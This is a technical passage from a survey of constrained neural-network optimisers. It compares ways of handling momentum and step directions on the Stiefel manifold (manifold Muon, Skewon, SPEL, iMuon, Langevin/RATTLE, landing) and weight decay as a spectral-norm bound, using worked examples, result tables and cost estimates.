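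On the circle, the point again moves from (1, 0) to (0.995, 0.0995), and its velocity becomes (−0.1, 1). This velocity is exactly tangent, but its length is now 1.005, so the method gains about as much speed as projection loses. Without friction, after 50 steps the speed would reach 1.40 and the point would have turned through 5.80 radians instead of 5. With the usual friction, an error of 0.5% per step hardly matters.

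Another version adds Adam's scaling. As in Pion, the scaling leaves the skew part intact, but it breaks WᵀV = 0, so the optimiser must project the scaled V back before using it. Only the plain version therefore has the advantage of never projecting the momentum.

### Cost and results with orthogonal attention

Kong and colleagues compared their method with Projected Stiefel SGD, a 2020 optimiser by Jun Li, Fuxin Li and Sinisa Todorovic that projects the momentum and applies an iterative Cayley transform to the weights. They counted the matrix products each method needs for an n×m weight matrix. Theirs needs 10 products of nm² multiplications each and 24 of m³, while Projected Stiefel SGD needs 57 of nm². For a 384×32 matrix, this is about 4.7 million multiplications against 22 million.

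Most of the difference comes from the Cayley iteration rather than from momentum. Running the iteration eight times takes 48 of the 57 products, and projecting the momentum takes the other 9. Running it only twice would reduce the total to 21 but would be less accurate.

The main test was a vision transformer with 6.3 million parameters, which Kong and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. A transformer's attention layers use query and key matrices to decide which parts of the input to combine, in several parallel heads. Here each head had its own 384×32 query and key matrices, and the constraint gave them orthonormal columns. The other weights were free. The table shows the average test errors over five runs, in per cent:

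| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained SGD with momentum | 9.75 | 32.61 |
| Penalty for non-orthogonality | 9.78 | 33.08 |
| Orthogonal, no momentum on the constrained matrices | 12.90 | 34.84 |
| Orthogonal, projected momentum | 8.90 | 31.71 |
| Orthogonal, Momentum Stiefel Optimizer | 8.32 | 30.20 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent on small batches of data. Also requiring the heads to be orthogonal to one another raised the new method's errors to 8.85% and 31.51%.

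The last two rows give the most direct comparison of ways to handle momentum. Both methods impose the same constraint, and Kong and colleagues tuned the settings of each. The new method did better by 0.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10, about three times the standard error, and by 1.51 points on CIFAR-100, more than five times the standard error. But the gain can't be credited to the momentum alone, because the methods also differ in their retractions and learning rates. The projected method used a learning rate of 1 for the orthogonal matrices and 0.1 for the rest, while the new one used 0.15 for both.

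The row without momentum shows that momentum helps greatly in this network, but it is not evidence of whether momentum should be projected, transported or integrated. With Adam, whether the constraint looked useful depended on the choice of optimiser. On CIFAR-10, the new method had a lower error than unconstrained Adam (8.46% against 9.52%), but Adam with projected momentum had a higher one (10.77%).

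These results are from 2022 and a very small model, so they are mainly of historical interest for language-model training.

### Constrained Langevin training

*Better Training using Weight-Constrained Stochastic Dynamics* (Leimkuhler, Vlaar and colleagues, 2021) takes another approach based on mechanics. It treats training as Langevin dynamics, the motion of a particle under a force, friction and random kicks. The strength of the kicks depends on a temperature τ. At τ = 0, the discretisation without a constraint becomes ordinary SGD with momentum, after a change of variables. Most of the paper's experiments use τ = 0, so their "Langevin" methods are mostly constrained versions of SGD.

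Their circle constraint limits each weight w separately to |w| ≤ r. It pairs the weight with an artificial variable ξ and requires

w² + ξ² = r²,

so the pair moves on a circle. The optimiser can rotate it exactly, together with its velocity, and no velocity is left behind. One side effect is that the tangent projection multiplies the push from the gradient by 1 − w²/r². A weight close to its limit therefore responds slowly, even to a gradient that would bring it back. The constraint also limits individual entries, so it controls the spectral norm only loosely.

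For orthogonal matrices, the algorithm alternates between a drift along the manifold, a push from the gradient, and friction with optional noise. The push and the friction change only the velocity, and a tangent projection follows each of them. The drift uses RATTLE, the integrator from molecular dynamics:

Ŵ = W + hZ,

W′ = Ŵ − WΛ, with Λ symmetric and chosen so that W′ᵀW′ = I,

Z′ = the tangent part of Z + (W′ − Ŵ)/h at W′.

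The last line applies the correction of the weights to the velocity too. Before the tangent projection, the new velocity equals the actual change in the weights divided by h. An optimiser that only projects the weights does not correct the velocity.

On the circle, the correction runs along the old radius rather than towards the nearest point. The weights move from (1, 0) to (0.99499, 0.1), and the corrected velocity is (−0.0501, 1). Projecting this velocity onto the tangent gives it a length of exactly 1. The point turns by 0.1002 radians per step, so after 50 steps it has covered 5.01 radians without losing speed. The disadvantage is that the equation for Λ has no solution if the step is too long, which on the unit circle means that h times the speed exceeds 1.

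In practice, Leimkuhler and colleagues approximate Λ with a few rounds of a simple iteration. *Constraint-Based Regularization of Neural Networks* (Leimkuhler, Pouchon and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the same scheme.

### Results against unconstrained training

The clearest numerical results come from the circle constraint with momentum. Leimkuhler and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, and a two-layer transformer on two standard collections of text. The table gives the best result for each method:

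| Task | Constrained | SGD with momentum | SGD with momentum and tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, test accuracy | 87.63% | 87.39% | 87.47% |
| Penn Treebank, validation loss | 4.81 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Wikitext-2, validation loss | 5.09 | 5.13 | 5.01 |

The constraint had a more visible effect on the Fashion-MNIST test loss, which was 0.386 with the constraint and 0.531 for the weight-decay run in the table. On text, however, tuned weight decay did better than the constraint. These comparisons measure the value of bounding individual weights, but they don't test the integrator, because no run imposed the same bound by projection.

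The orthogonal version of the constrained method has no momentum. It takes an ordinary gradient step and then returns the weights to the manifold. On a task with two interleaved spirals of points, it clearly beat ordinary SGD, orthogonal initialisation and an orthogonality penalty once the network had more than three hidden layers. This success is therefore evidence for a projection method.

Leimkuhler and colleagues used the version with RATTLE-style momentum to train ResNet-34, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. It did much better than SGD with momentum when neither used weight decay, but this again compares a constrained network with an unconstrained one. They state that they do not claim better empirical results than other methods for optimisation on manifolds.

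### Experiments that keep the constraint and change the momentum

A more direct test would keep the weights on the constraint set in every run and vary how momentum is treated. Kong and colleagues come close to this in a smaller experiment on finding the largest eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix. They ran Projected Stiefel SGD with their own polar retraction and without its momentum projection. The weights stayed orthogonal to machine precision, but the method converged more slowly than both the original version with momentum projection and the Momentum Stiefel Optimizer.

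The retraction also changed, but it probably did not cause the slowdown, because more accurate retractions improved the final result in the same series of tests. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that satisfying the constraint on the weights is not enough. However, it used exact gradients, so momentum could build up over many consistent steps. In a network, noise makes successive gradients agree less.

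The best evidence from language models comes from Pion. Shi and colleagues compared three kinds of momentum on their 60-million-parameter model, each of which preserves the singular values of the weights:

- The version with ordinary momentum averages gradients as they are and extracts the rotations from the average. It needs the least memory and computation.
- The transported version also applies each step's rotations to the stored momentum, M ← exp(−ηG_left) M exp(−ηG_right). The optimiser has already computed these matrices, so the additional cost is a few products and no memory.
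- The version described earlier averages G_left and G_right.

Transported momentum consistently converged faster than ordinary momentum and almost as fast as the version that averages G_left and G_right, which was the fastest. Every version extracts proper rotations before it moves the weights, so the difference must come from how the versions combine old and new gradients.

The circle example predicts a smaller effect. Turns in Pion's largest run averaged an estimated 0.005 radians per step. At that angle and a momentum factor of 0.9, uncorrected momentum loses only about 0.2% of its useful component. The loss could be greater in the 60-million-parameter runs, because the angles there may have been larger and some planes turn much faster than the average. The comparison leaves out the remedy that takes the least computation, which is to project the stored momentum after every step. On the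 circle, this projection recovers nearly all of the loss, so Pion's results support correcting the momentum but don't show that it needs full transport.

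## How is the best step found when a matrix must stay orthogonal?

An optimiser that keeps its momentum tangent to the constraint set must still choose a tangent direction for each step, and the best one depends on how it measures the step's length. With the Frobenius norm, the best direction is the tangent part of the gradient, rescaled to the right length. Muon uses the spectral norm, which makes the best direction on the Stiefel manifold much harder to find. An exact formula for rectangular matrices appeared only in August 2026, after a series of iterative and approximate methods.

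### The Stiefel Muon problem

Let W be an n×p weight matrix with orthonormal columns, where n is at least p, and let M be the gradient or the momentum. The problem is to find the direction B that solves

minimise ⟨M, B⟩ subject to ‖B‖ ≤ 1 and WᵀB + BᵀW = 0.

Here ⟨M, B⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products of M and B, and ‖B‖ is the spectral norm of B. ⟨M, B⟩ predicts how much the loss changes per unit of learning rate when the weights move along B. The optimiser adds ηB to the weights and then retracts them to the manifold. Thinking Machines call this optimiser manifold Muon.

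Without the tangent condition, the answer is Muon's usual direction, −msign(M). If W is square, the tangent condition adds little difficulty. Every tangent direction then has the form WS with S skew-symmetric, and WS has the same spectral norm as S because W is orthogonal. Only the skew-symmetric part of WᵀM affects the slope, where skew(X) = ½(X − Xᵀ). The matrix sign of a skew-symmetric matrix is also skew-symmetric, so the best direction is

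B = −W msign(skew(WᵀM)).

The columns of a rectangular W span only p of the n dimensions, so a tangent step can also tilt them into the other n − p. Let W⊥ be a matrix whose orthonormal columns span those remaining dimensions. Every tangent direction has the form WS + W⊥T, where S is skew-symmetric and T is unrestricted. The norm limit applies to S and T stacked on top of each other, so a larger S leaves less room for T. The top block of the stacked gradient's matrix sign is usually not skew-symmetric, so the resulting step leaves the tangent space. Projecting it back can break the norm limit. *iMuon* (Li, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a 3×2 matrix of spectral norm 1 whose tangent projection has norm √5/2, or about 1.12.

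According to the Thinking Machines essay, Bernstein solved the square case in late 2024 and posed the rectangular case as an open problem. Jianlin Su found a numerical solution in 2025 but, in kexue.fm's *Steepest Descent on Manifolds*, suspected that no simple formula existed.

### A Muon step that projection erases

Taking an ordinary Muon step and then projecting the weights back to the manifold would be easier, but it can fail completely. The following example of this is an original calculation, not one from the literature. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, and let M have rows (2, 3) and (1, 0). Then msign(M) has rows (0.447, 0.894) and (0.894, −0.447). This is a reflection, a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

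The Muon step gives I − η·msign(M), which is symmetric with eigenvalues 1 − η and 1 + η. Both are positive for any learning rate η below one, and the nearest orthogonal matrix to a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues is the identity. Projection therefore returns the weights to their starting point, and they will never move if the gradient stays the same.

However, the weights are not at a minimum. The tangent directions at the identity are the multiples of the matrix J with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The slope along J is −3 + 1 = −2, and J has spectral norm one, so it is the best tangent direction.

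Projection alone does not cause the failure, since an ordinary gradient step with η = 0.1, followed by the same projection, rotates the weights by 0.111 radians in the right direction. For small steps, projection preserves the tangent part of an update to first order. However, msign(M) has no tangent part, even though M does, because the matrix sign mixes the skew-symmetric part of the gradient with the symmetric part, which is irrelevant on the manifold.

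*Manifold constrained steepest descent for smooth and closed-set optimization* (Yang and Lai, 2026) gives a similar example on the unit circle. The loss is 2z₁ + z₂, the current point is (1, 0), and the size of a step is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The best unconstrained step points straight inwards, so projection removes all of it.

The 2×2 case depends on a specially chosen gradient, and large enough noise between batches would disturb it. Every 2×2 matrix with a negative determinant has a reflection as its matrix sign, so the weights don't move until the noise changes the sign of the determinant. For example, raising the lower-right entry of M from 0 to 2 turns the weights by 0.049 radians at η = 0.1, about half as far as the best tangent step turns them. In larger matrices, the matrix sign is exactly symmetric only for special gradients, so noise would normally cause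 some movement.

Newton–Schulz iteration would also disturb the example, because it leaves the singular values of the update slightly unequal. The weights then turn the right way if the update's larger singular value corresponds to M's larger singular value, and the wrong way otherwise.

The reduction in slope is usually less severe. For a large square matrix whose gradient has independent random entries, random matrix theory predicts that plain Muon followed by projection gets about 71% (1/√2) of the best possible slope at the same learning rate. The network still trains, but more slowly than one would expect from the learning rate.

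### Iterative solvers

The first solvers for rectangular matrices all add a term to the gradient M that changes its matrix sign but not the slope of any tangent step. The term is WL, where L is a symmetric p×p matrix, and it leaves these slopes unchanged because it is perpendicular to every tangent direction. If some L makes msign(M + WL) tangent, then −msign(M + WL) is the best tangent direction, since it is the best of all directions for the altered gradient. In the 2×2 example, the L with rows (−2, −2) and (−2, 0) turns M into the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is its own matrix sign.

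Bernstein's method, published in September 2025, finds L by dual ascent. The right L minimises the sum of the singular values of M + WL, which is a convex problem that gradient steps can solve. At each step, the optimiser computes a new matrix sign, Φ = msign(M + WL), and changes L in proportion to −(WᵀΦ + ΦᵀW), which is zero once Φ is tangent. After the last step, the optimiser subtracts ηΦ from the weights and applies the matrix sign to the result as a retraction.

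Thinking Machines tested manifold Muon on CIFAR-10 with a small network, three epochs and three random seeds. It reached higher training and test accuracy than AdamW at several weight-decay settings, and the singular values stayed close to one, but each step took longer. To shorten the steps, Bernstein suggests using fewer inner steps, or adding momentum and continuing the dual ascent from one training step to the next. He describes the experiment as a sanity check. The only comparison is with AdamW, so the experiment doesn't show whether solving the tangent problem is better than projecting an ordinary Muon step.

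Su's method solves for L by fixed-point iteration. With Q = (M + WL)ᵀΦ, the tangent condition becomes

QL + LQ = −(QWᵀM + MᵀWQ).

For a given Q, this is a Lyapunov equation, which is linear in L. The method starts from L = −½(WᵀM + MᵀW), the exact solution for square matrices, then alternates between computing Q and solving for L. Both steps can use the same singular value decomposition, so each round needs only one, but graphics processors are poorly suited to computing it.

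The exact solution also makes the retraction very cheap in most cases. If M + WL has full rank, Φ has orthonormal columns, and

(W − ηΦ)ᵀ(W − ηΦ) = (1 + η²)I.

Dividing the new weights by √(1 + η²) then returns them to the manifold, as in Bernstein's rule for the sphere. Rounding errors accumulate, so kexue.fm recommends at least 32-bit precision for these calculations unless the optimiser periodically applies the matrix sign to the weights.

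Franz Louis Cesista proposed two faster heuristics. One alternates between projecting the direction onto the tangent space and taking its matrix sign. The other fixes the direction of the rotation within the columns' span and searches over its size. Su compared them with his own method on an 8×4 example chosen to bring out the differences. His method reached a slope of about −90, against −70 for alternating projection and −80 for the search. On random 100×50 matrices, five to ten rounds were enough, and alternating projection came very close to Su's solution, while the search did worse.

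Cesista later developed a more general solver that keeps two copies of the direction, one within the norm limit and one in the tangent space, and makes them agree over up to 200 iterations. In Cesista's tests, all the methods performed similarly on full-rank gradients. When the gradient had lower rank, alternating projection was clearly worse, and the two-copy solver found directions that were better aligned with the gradient and closer to the tangent space.

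### Two easier problems

In January 2026, Yang and Lai proposed avoiding the inner loop altogether. Their method, SPEL, projects the gradient onto the tangent space before taking the matrix sign:

W ← msign(W − η·msign(P(M))).

Here P is the tangent projection that the last section applied to momentum. The outer matrix sign projects the weights back to the manifold. The inner one can take the direction out of the tangent space, so the outer one may again have to correct a first-order error. But the step can't get stuck as it did in the 2×2 example, because to first order the slope of the projected step is minus the sum of the singular values of P(M), which is zero only when the tangent gradient is zero. SPEL gives the exact best direction for square matrices, and the result of the first round of Cesista's alternating projection for rectangular ones.

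Yang and Lai also prove that, with exact gradients and suitably decreasing steps, the smallest tangent gradient found in T steps shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T. The same proof gives the same rate for exact manifold Muon, up to a constant factor. The guarantee is therefore no reason to solve the tangent problem exactly.

The May 2026 method of Li and colleagues, iMuon, keeps the step tangent and relaxes the norm limit instead. It limits S and T separately, so each block has its own solution:

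B = −W msign(skew(WᵀM)) − W⊥ msign(W⊥ᵀM).

The combined step can have a spectral norm of up to √2, so the learning rate no longer gives the step's exact size. The relaxation can also double the squared step length in the convergence bound, which makes the bound up to √2 times larger.

Treating the blocks separately also causes a problem when the loss depends only on the space that the columns of W span, as in ordinary principal component analysis. In exact arithmetic, skew(WᵀM) is then zero, but rounding leaves tiny random entries. The matrix sign enlarges them into a full-sized rotation that does nothing to lower the loss. Li and colleagues suggest setting this block to zero when it is small enough relative to the other one.

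### The exact formula

In August 2026, Solonko, Molozhavenko and Rakhuba (2026), in *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update*, solved the rectangular case by multiplying W from the left instead of the right. If Y is a skew-symmetric n×n matrix, YW is always tangent, the property that Zeng and colleagues' momentum method Landom relies on. The slope along YW is

⟨M, YW⟩ = ⟨MWᵀ, Y⟩ = ⟨skew(MWᵀ), Y⟩.

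The last equality holds because a skew-symmetric matrix is perpendicular to every symmetric one. If Y has norm at most one, then so does YW. The best such Y is the negative matrix sign of skew(MWᵀ), which is automatically skew-symmetric, so the step is

B = −msign(skew(MWᵀ)) W.

Landom takes the same step, but from an average over past gradients.

The difficult part is proving that this is the best of all tangent directions. Every tangent direction B equals YW for many different Y, but it is not obvious that any of these Y has a norm no larger than B's. If none did, the limit on Y would exclude some allowed steps, and the formula would solve only a restricted version of the problem.

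In the coordinates given by W and W⊥, Y has the blocks

[ S  −Tᵀ ]
[ T   D  ]

where B = WS + W⊥T. The skew-symmetric block D rotates only the dimensions outside the span of W, so it affects neither B nor the slope. It does affect the norm of Y. For example, let n = 4 and p = 2, with S = 0.6J and T = 0.8I, where J is the quarter-turn from the 2×2 example. B then has norm 1. With D = 0, the norm of Y is about 1.15, but with D = −0.6J it is exactly 1.

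A suitable D always exists, by a 1982 theorem of Davis, Kahan and Weinberger. Under this theorem, one can fill in the missing corner of a block matrix so that the norm of the whole is no larger than that of its known block row or block column, whichever is greater. Here, the known block row and block column both have the same norm as B. The D from the theorem may not be skew-symmetric, but taking the skew-symmetric part of the whole matrix leaves the other blocks unchanged and cannot increase the norm. The matrices YW with ‖Y‖ ≤ 1 are therefore exactly the tangent directions with ‖B‖ ≤ 1, so the two problems are equivalent and the formula needs no relaxation.

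Solonko and colleagues call this optimiser Skewon and give two algorithms. The direct one forms the n×n matrix skew(MWᵀ) in O(n²p) operations and approximates its matrix sign by Newton–Schulz iteration in O(n³) operations. It then takes the skew-symmetric part again to remove rounding errors, multiplies by W and retracts.

The other algorithm is for tall matrices, with n at least 2p. The columns of skew(MWᵀ) all lie in the space spanned by the columns of W and M, so its rank is at most 2p. A QR decomposition of W and M placed side by side reduces the problem to finding the matrix sign of a 2p×2p matrix. This takes on the order of p³ operations and the other steps take on the order of np², so the total grows at the same rate as Muon's, though with a larger constant.

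### How much better is the exact direction?

Adding a third row to the 2×2 example allows a comparison of the methods on a rectangular matrix. Let W have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let M have rows (2, 3), (1, 0) and (0, 4). Then skew(MWᵀ) has singular values √5, √5 and 0, and the best slope is minus their sum, −2√5 ≈ −4.47. For the two methods that leave the tangent space, the table uses the tangent part of the step, because only that part remains to first order after projection.

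| Method | Slope | Spectral norm of the tangent part | Slope per unit of norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Muon, then projection | −3.45 | 0.95 | −3.64 |
| SPEL | −5.12 | 1.15 | −4.45 |
| iMuon | −6.00 | 1.41 | −4.24 |
| Exact solution | −4.47 | 1.00 | −4.47 |

SPEL and iMuon have steeper slopes than the exact solution only because their steps are longer. Tuning the learning rate would remove this difference, so the last column is the fairer comparison. In this example, SPEL's direction is within 1% of the best, iMuon's is 5% worse and plain Muon's is 19% worse. Most of the improvement over plain Muon comes from projecting the gradient before taking its matrix sign.

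More rounds of alternating projection would not help here. Each round sets both singular values of the direction to one, whereas those of the best direction are 1 and 0.447. The rounds slowly converge to a pure rotation with a slope of only −2. (The unequal singular values also mean that dividing by √(1 + η²) would not retract the exact step in this example.)

The experiments also suggest that finding the exact direction justifies little extra computing time. In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Yang and Lai compared the methods on a weighted form of principal component analysis, with a 512×32 orthogonal matrix and exact gradients. They tuned each method's learning rate separately and ran each for about ten seconds on a laptop. SPEL came closest to the minimum. The remaining gap to the minimum was about twice as large for Skewon and Su's method, six times as large for Bernstein's,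 and nine times as large for another iterative solver. All the methods computed their matrix signs by singular value decomposition, so the ranking could change on a graphics processor with Newton–Schulz iteration.

Li and colleagues compared the two relaxations on a classifier for CIFAR-100. They kept an existing image network fixed and trained only a 512×400 orthogonal matrix on its outputs. Over three seeds, iMuon reached an average test accuracy of 55.3%, SPEL 54.5%, and gradient descent with normalised tangent steps 54.2%. The standard deviations were between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points, so the results don't clearly show which method is best.

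Solonko and colleagues tested how quickly and accurately each method solves the tangent problem. They used random orthogonal matrices and random gradients, and measured each method's error against a solution from a general convex solver with a tolerance of 10⁻¹¹. One series fixed n at 64 and varied p, another fixed p at 4 and varied n, and a third used 64×32 matrices to plot error against computing time. The iterative methods took five inner steps in the first two series, and the curves show the median of 50 runs at each size.

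These tests are useful for checking the formula but provide little evidence about training. The main matrix sizes are far smaller than those in a language model, the timings come from a desktop CPU, and the experiments do not train a network. Skewon also used exact matrix signs, although Newton–Schulz iteration would be the natural choice for large layers. Measuring error against the exact solution puts iMuon at a disadvantage because it intentionally solves a different problem.

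### The cost in a real network

*Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026), which studies whether different types of layer should have different constraints, later used manifold Muon to train a language model similar to GPT-2 small for 50,000 steps. It used Bernstein's solver with 20 dual-ascent steps per update. If computing one matrix sign takes 2% to 17% of Muon's training time, the range given earlier, computing 20 more per update would lengthen training by roughly 40% to 340%.

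The November 2026 paper *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* cites the exact formula and describes full-width and thin-QR solvers, which appear to match the two Skewon algorithms. Its manifold Muon runs multiply the orthogonal matrix by a trainable gain, which is either one number per row or a full symmetric positive-definite matrix. The gain restores some or all of the freedom in the singular values that the Stiefel manifold removes. OrthMuon uses the same kinds of gain and the same retraction, but projects an ordinary Muon update onto the tangent space. Comparing OrthMuon with manifold Muon at matching gains therefore tests the choice of tangent direction separately from the constraint.

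The formulas give these approximate costs for finding the direction for a 4,096×1,024 matrix, with five Newton–Schulz passes per matrix sign:

| Method | Matrix signs needed | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, no constraint | one, 4,096×1,024 | 97 |
| SPEL | one, 4,096×1,024 | 114 |
| iMuon | one, 4,096×1,024, and one, 1,024×1,024 | 155 |
| Skewon for tall matrices | one, 2,048×2,048 | 375 |
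| Skewon, direct | one, 4,096×4,096 | 2,130 |
| Dual ascent, 20 steps | twenty-one, 4,096×1,024 | 2,380 |

For this shape, the tall version of Skewon takes less than a sixth of the operations of dual ascent, while the direct version saves very little. SPEL and iMuon also need a retraction, which adds 97 billion operations if it uses a matrix sign. Skewon can usually divide by √(1 + η²) instead and apply the matrix sign only occasionally. Including the retraction, SPEL needs about 211 billion operations per step, and the tall version of Skewon needs a little under twice as many. The gap may be wider in practice because the QR decomposition runs less efficiently on GPUs than matrix products do.

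Square layers do not have this trade-off. Computing the exact direction takes one matrix sign of the same size as Muon's and two additional matrix products, so relaxing the problem has no benefit.

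## Can weights be held near a constraint without projection or exact steps?

An optimiser can also keep weights near a constraint set by pulling them slightly towards it at every step, without computing the nearest allowed matrix or the best tangent direction. Weight decay does this for a norm ball, and the landing method does it for orthogonal matrices. Weight decay can keep the weights inside the ball at every step, while landing lets them drift a small, bounded distance from the set of orthogonal matrices.

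### Bounded steps with weight decay

Let U be an update whose spectral norm is at most one, such as an exact Muon update, and let the optimiser apply

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU,

with ηλ at most one. If the spectral norm ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ before the step, then

‖(1 − ηλ)W − ηU‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η‖U‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ.

The weights therefore never leave the ball of radius 1/λ, whatever the gradients are. (The soft cap starts from the same worst-case sum and adds a correction, so its limit can be tighter than 1/λ.)

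The learning rate doesn't affect the limit, only how fast the weights can approach it. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, the limit is 10, and each step closes at most 0.2% of the gap between the norm and the limit. Even if every update lengthens the weights as much as possible, the gap takes about 347 steps to halve, so a matrix that starts with norm 1 only reaches norm 5.5 in that time. Weights outside the ball return at the same rate or faster, so a norm of 20 falls to 15 or less in 347 steps. At a small fine-tuning learning rate such as η = 0.0001, with the same λ, 1,000 steps may remove only 1% of the excess.

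Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove the result for any norm. They also check it by training ResNet-18, an image network, with λ = 2, which gives a limit of 0.5 on the singular values. Those that started above the limit fell below it within about 400 steps and stayed there. The limit also held in larger image networks and in language models with 100 and 300 million parameters.

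### Muon as a Frank–Wolfe method

Muon with weight decay is also a Frank–Wolfe method, as mentioned earlier. Such methods aim each step at the point of the allowed set where the loss would be lowest if it were linear. Pethick, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs*, built a family of optimisers on this idea. For the spectral-norm ball of radius 1/λ and momentum M, the target is −(1/λ)msign(M). Moving a fraction ηλ of the way there gives

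(1 − ηλ)W + ηλ·(−(1/λ)msign(M)) = (1 − ηλ)W − η·msign(M),

which is Muon with weight decay. With the settings above, each step moves W 0.2% of the way towards a matrix whose non-zero singular values all equal 10.

Pethick and colleagues argue that weight decay is more practical than projecting onto the ball, because gradients usually have low rank, which makes their singular value decomposition easy to approximate, while weights do not. The argument is weaker for optimisers that use Newton–Schulz iteration, which takes as many operations for a gradient as for a weight matrix of the same shape. Weight decay still avoids the extra computation of a projection, though, because Muon has to compute msign(M) anyway.

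The norm limit had little effect on the loss of a large model. Pethick and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with their optimiser, Scion, which uses a norm suited to each layer. The validation loss was 2.890 with the limit and 2.882 without it, compared with 2.909 for Muon and 3.024 for Adam.

### The problem that Muon with decay solves

Staying in the ball doesn't guarantee that the optimiser finds a good point there, as *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* points out. Chen and colleagues address this with Lion-K, a family of optimisers in which a convex function K determines how momentum becomes an update. If K is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, the update is the matrix sign and the optimiser is Muon. With weight decay, a Lion-K optimiser minimises

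L(W) + (1/λ)K*(λW),

where K*(X) is the largest value of ⟨X, Y⟩ − K(Y) over all matrices Y. For the nuclear norm, this value is zero if X has spectral norm at most one. Otherwise some Y makes the difference positive, and scaling up that Y makes it as large as one likes, so K* is infinite. The extra term therefore leaves the loss unchanged inside the ball of radius 1/λ and excludes everything outside it.

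A single weight w shows how this differs from an ordinary penalty on large weights. With λ = 0.1, the limit on |w| is 10. If the loss is ½(w − 20)², the optimiser drives w to 10, the best allowed value. If the loss is ½(w − 4)², w settles into a narrow band around 4, because each update has size η, which outweighs the decay of 0.4η. Gradient descent with the same weight decay would stop at 3.64, where the gradient and the decay balance.

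Noisy gradients weaken this result. Suppose each gradient in the last example contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation one, and the optimiser has no momentum. Near the minimum, the update then often has the wrong sign, so its average is much smaller than η. The weight settles at about 3.54, so decay now shrinks it even though it is well inside the ball.

The convergence theorems have the same limitation. Chen and colleagues measure progress by

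S(W) = ‖G‖_* + λ⟨W, G⟩,

where ‖G‖_* is the nuclear norm of the gradient. Inside the ball, S is zero exactly when no allowed change to the weights lowers the loss to first order. (It equals λ times the Frank–Wolfe gap, the measure that Pethick and colleagues use.) With exact gradients, the smallest S in T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. With noisy gradients, the bound has an additional term that larger batches reduce but longer training does not.

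Chen and colleagues also state that the weights converge to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum if the learning rate decays suitably and the noise vanishes. Their proof has a gap, because it infers convergence from successive changes shrinking to zero. The partial sums of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grow without limit even though their successive changes also shrink to zero. The 1/√T result doesn't depend on this inference.

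### When the limit fails or is too loose

If the updates have spectral norm at most b instead of one, the limit becomes b/λ. Newton–Schulz iteration with Muon's usual coefficients can return singular values of up to 1.20, so λ = 0.1 gives a limit of 12. Scion multiplies a layer's update by √(d_out/d_in), which doubles the limit for a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

AdamW does not usefully limit the spectral norm of the weights. Its updates have entries of roughly size one or less, so weight decay limits individual weights to about 1/λ. But a 1,024×1,024 matrix with entries of size one can have a spectral norm of 1,024, so with λ = 0.1 the limit on the spectral norm is about 10,000.

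Even for Muon, the limit may be far above the norms that occur in training, because reaching it would take hundreds of updates that all lengthen the same singular directions. If updates pointed in independent random directions, growth and decay would balance at a typical singular value of about √(η/(2λ)), or 0.32 for the settings above. Momentum makes successive updates similar, and with μ = 0.95 this would raise the typical value to about 2 and the largest in a square matrix to about 4. These rough estimates suggest that weights can stay below a limit of 10 without ever being affected by it. Decay would then matter mainly because it controls the angular step. The tests by Chen and colleagues used λ = 2 and λ = 4, so their limits were 20 and 40 times tighter than at λ = 0.1.

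### The landing method

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, so it can't hold them on the Stiefel manifold. Ablin and Peyré (2021), in *Fast and accurate optimization on the orthogonal manifold without retraction*, proposed a pull towards the orthogonal matrices instead. Their landing method uses the update

W ← W − η[skew(GWᵀ)W + κW(WᵀW − I)],

where κ sets the strength of the pull. The first term lowers the loss by rotating W, so to first order it leaves the singular values unchanged. The second term is κ times the gradient of ¼‖WᵀW − I‖_F² and changes only the singular values:

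σ ← σ − ηκσ(σ² − 1).

With η = 0.1 and κ = 1, the rule moves a singular value of 1.1 to 1.077 and one of 0.9 to 0.917. If ηκ were ½, the rule would be 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, the simplest Newton–Schulz iteration, so landing in effect spreads a Newton–Schulz projection over many training steps.

The two terms are perpendicular, so the pull toward orthogonality doesn't interfere with lowering the loss, whereas an orthogonality penalty added to the loss does. For a single weight, orthogonality means w = 1 or w = −1. If the loss is −w and κ = 1, the penalty method settles at 1.32, where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel. Landing settles at exactly 1 from any positive start, because a 1×1 matrix has no skew-symmetric part and only the pull remains. In general, for any κ, landing stops at an invertible matrix only if the matrix is orthogonal and its tangent gradient is zero. The landing update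 takes three matrix products, and the penalty takes two.

### Drift and the safe step size

Each rotation step leaves the manifold at second order. If the skew-symmetric matrix has size a, the step adds about η²a² to the violation WᵀW − I, and the pull removes a fraction 2ηκ of the violation already there. The two balance at a violation of about

ηa²/(2κ).

With η = 0.1 and a = κ = 1, this estimate is 0.05, or singular values of about 1.025. Ablin and Peyré derive the same estimate for noisy gradients and find it close to the drift in their experiments. The drift vanishes with the gradient near a minimum, so the weights reach the manifold. Gradients from small batches don't vanish, so the learning rate has to fall too for the weights to get there.

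A very large step could take the weights too far for the pull to bring them back, so the method limits the step size. Zeng and colleagues derive a simple version of this rule for their optimiser Landom. Let d be the spectral norm of WᵀW − I, and m the spectral norm of the whole expression in square brackets. For 2ηκ ≤ 1, the violation after the step is at most

d − 2ηκd(1 − d) + η²m².

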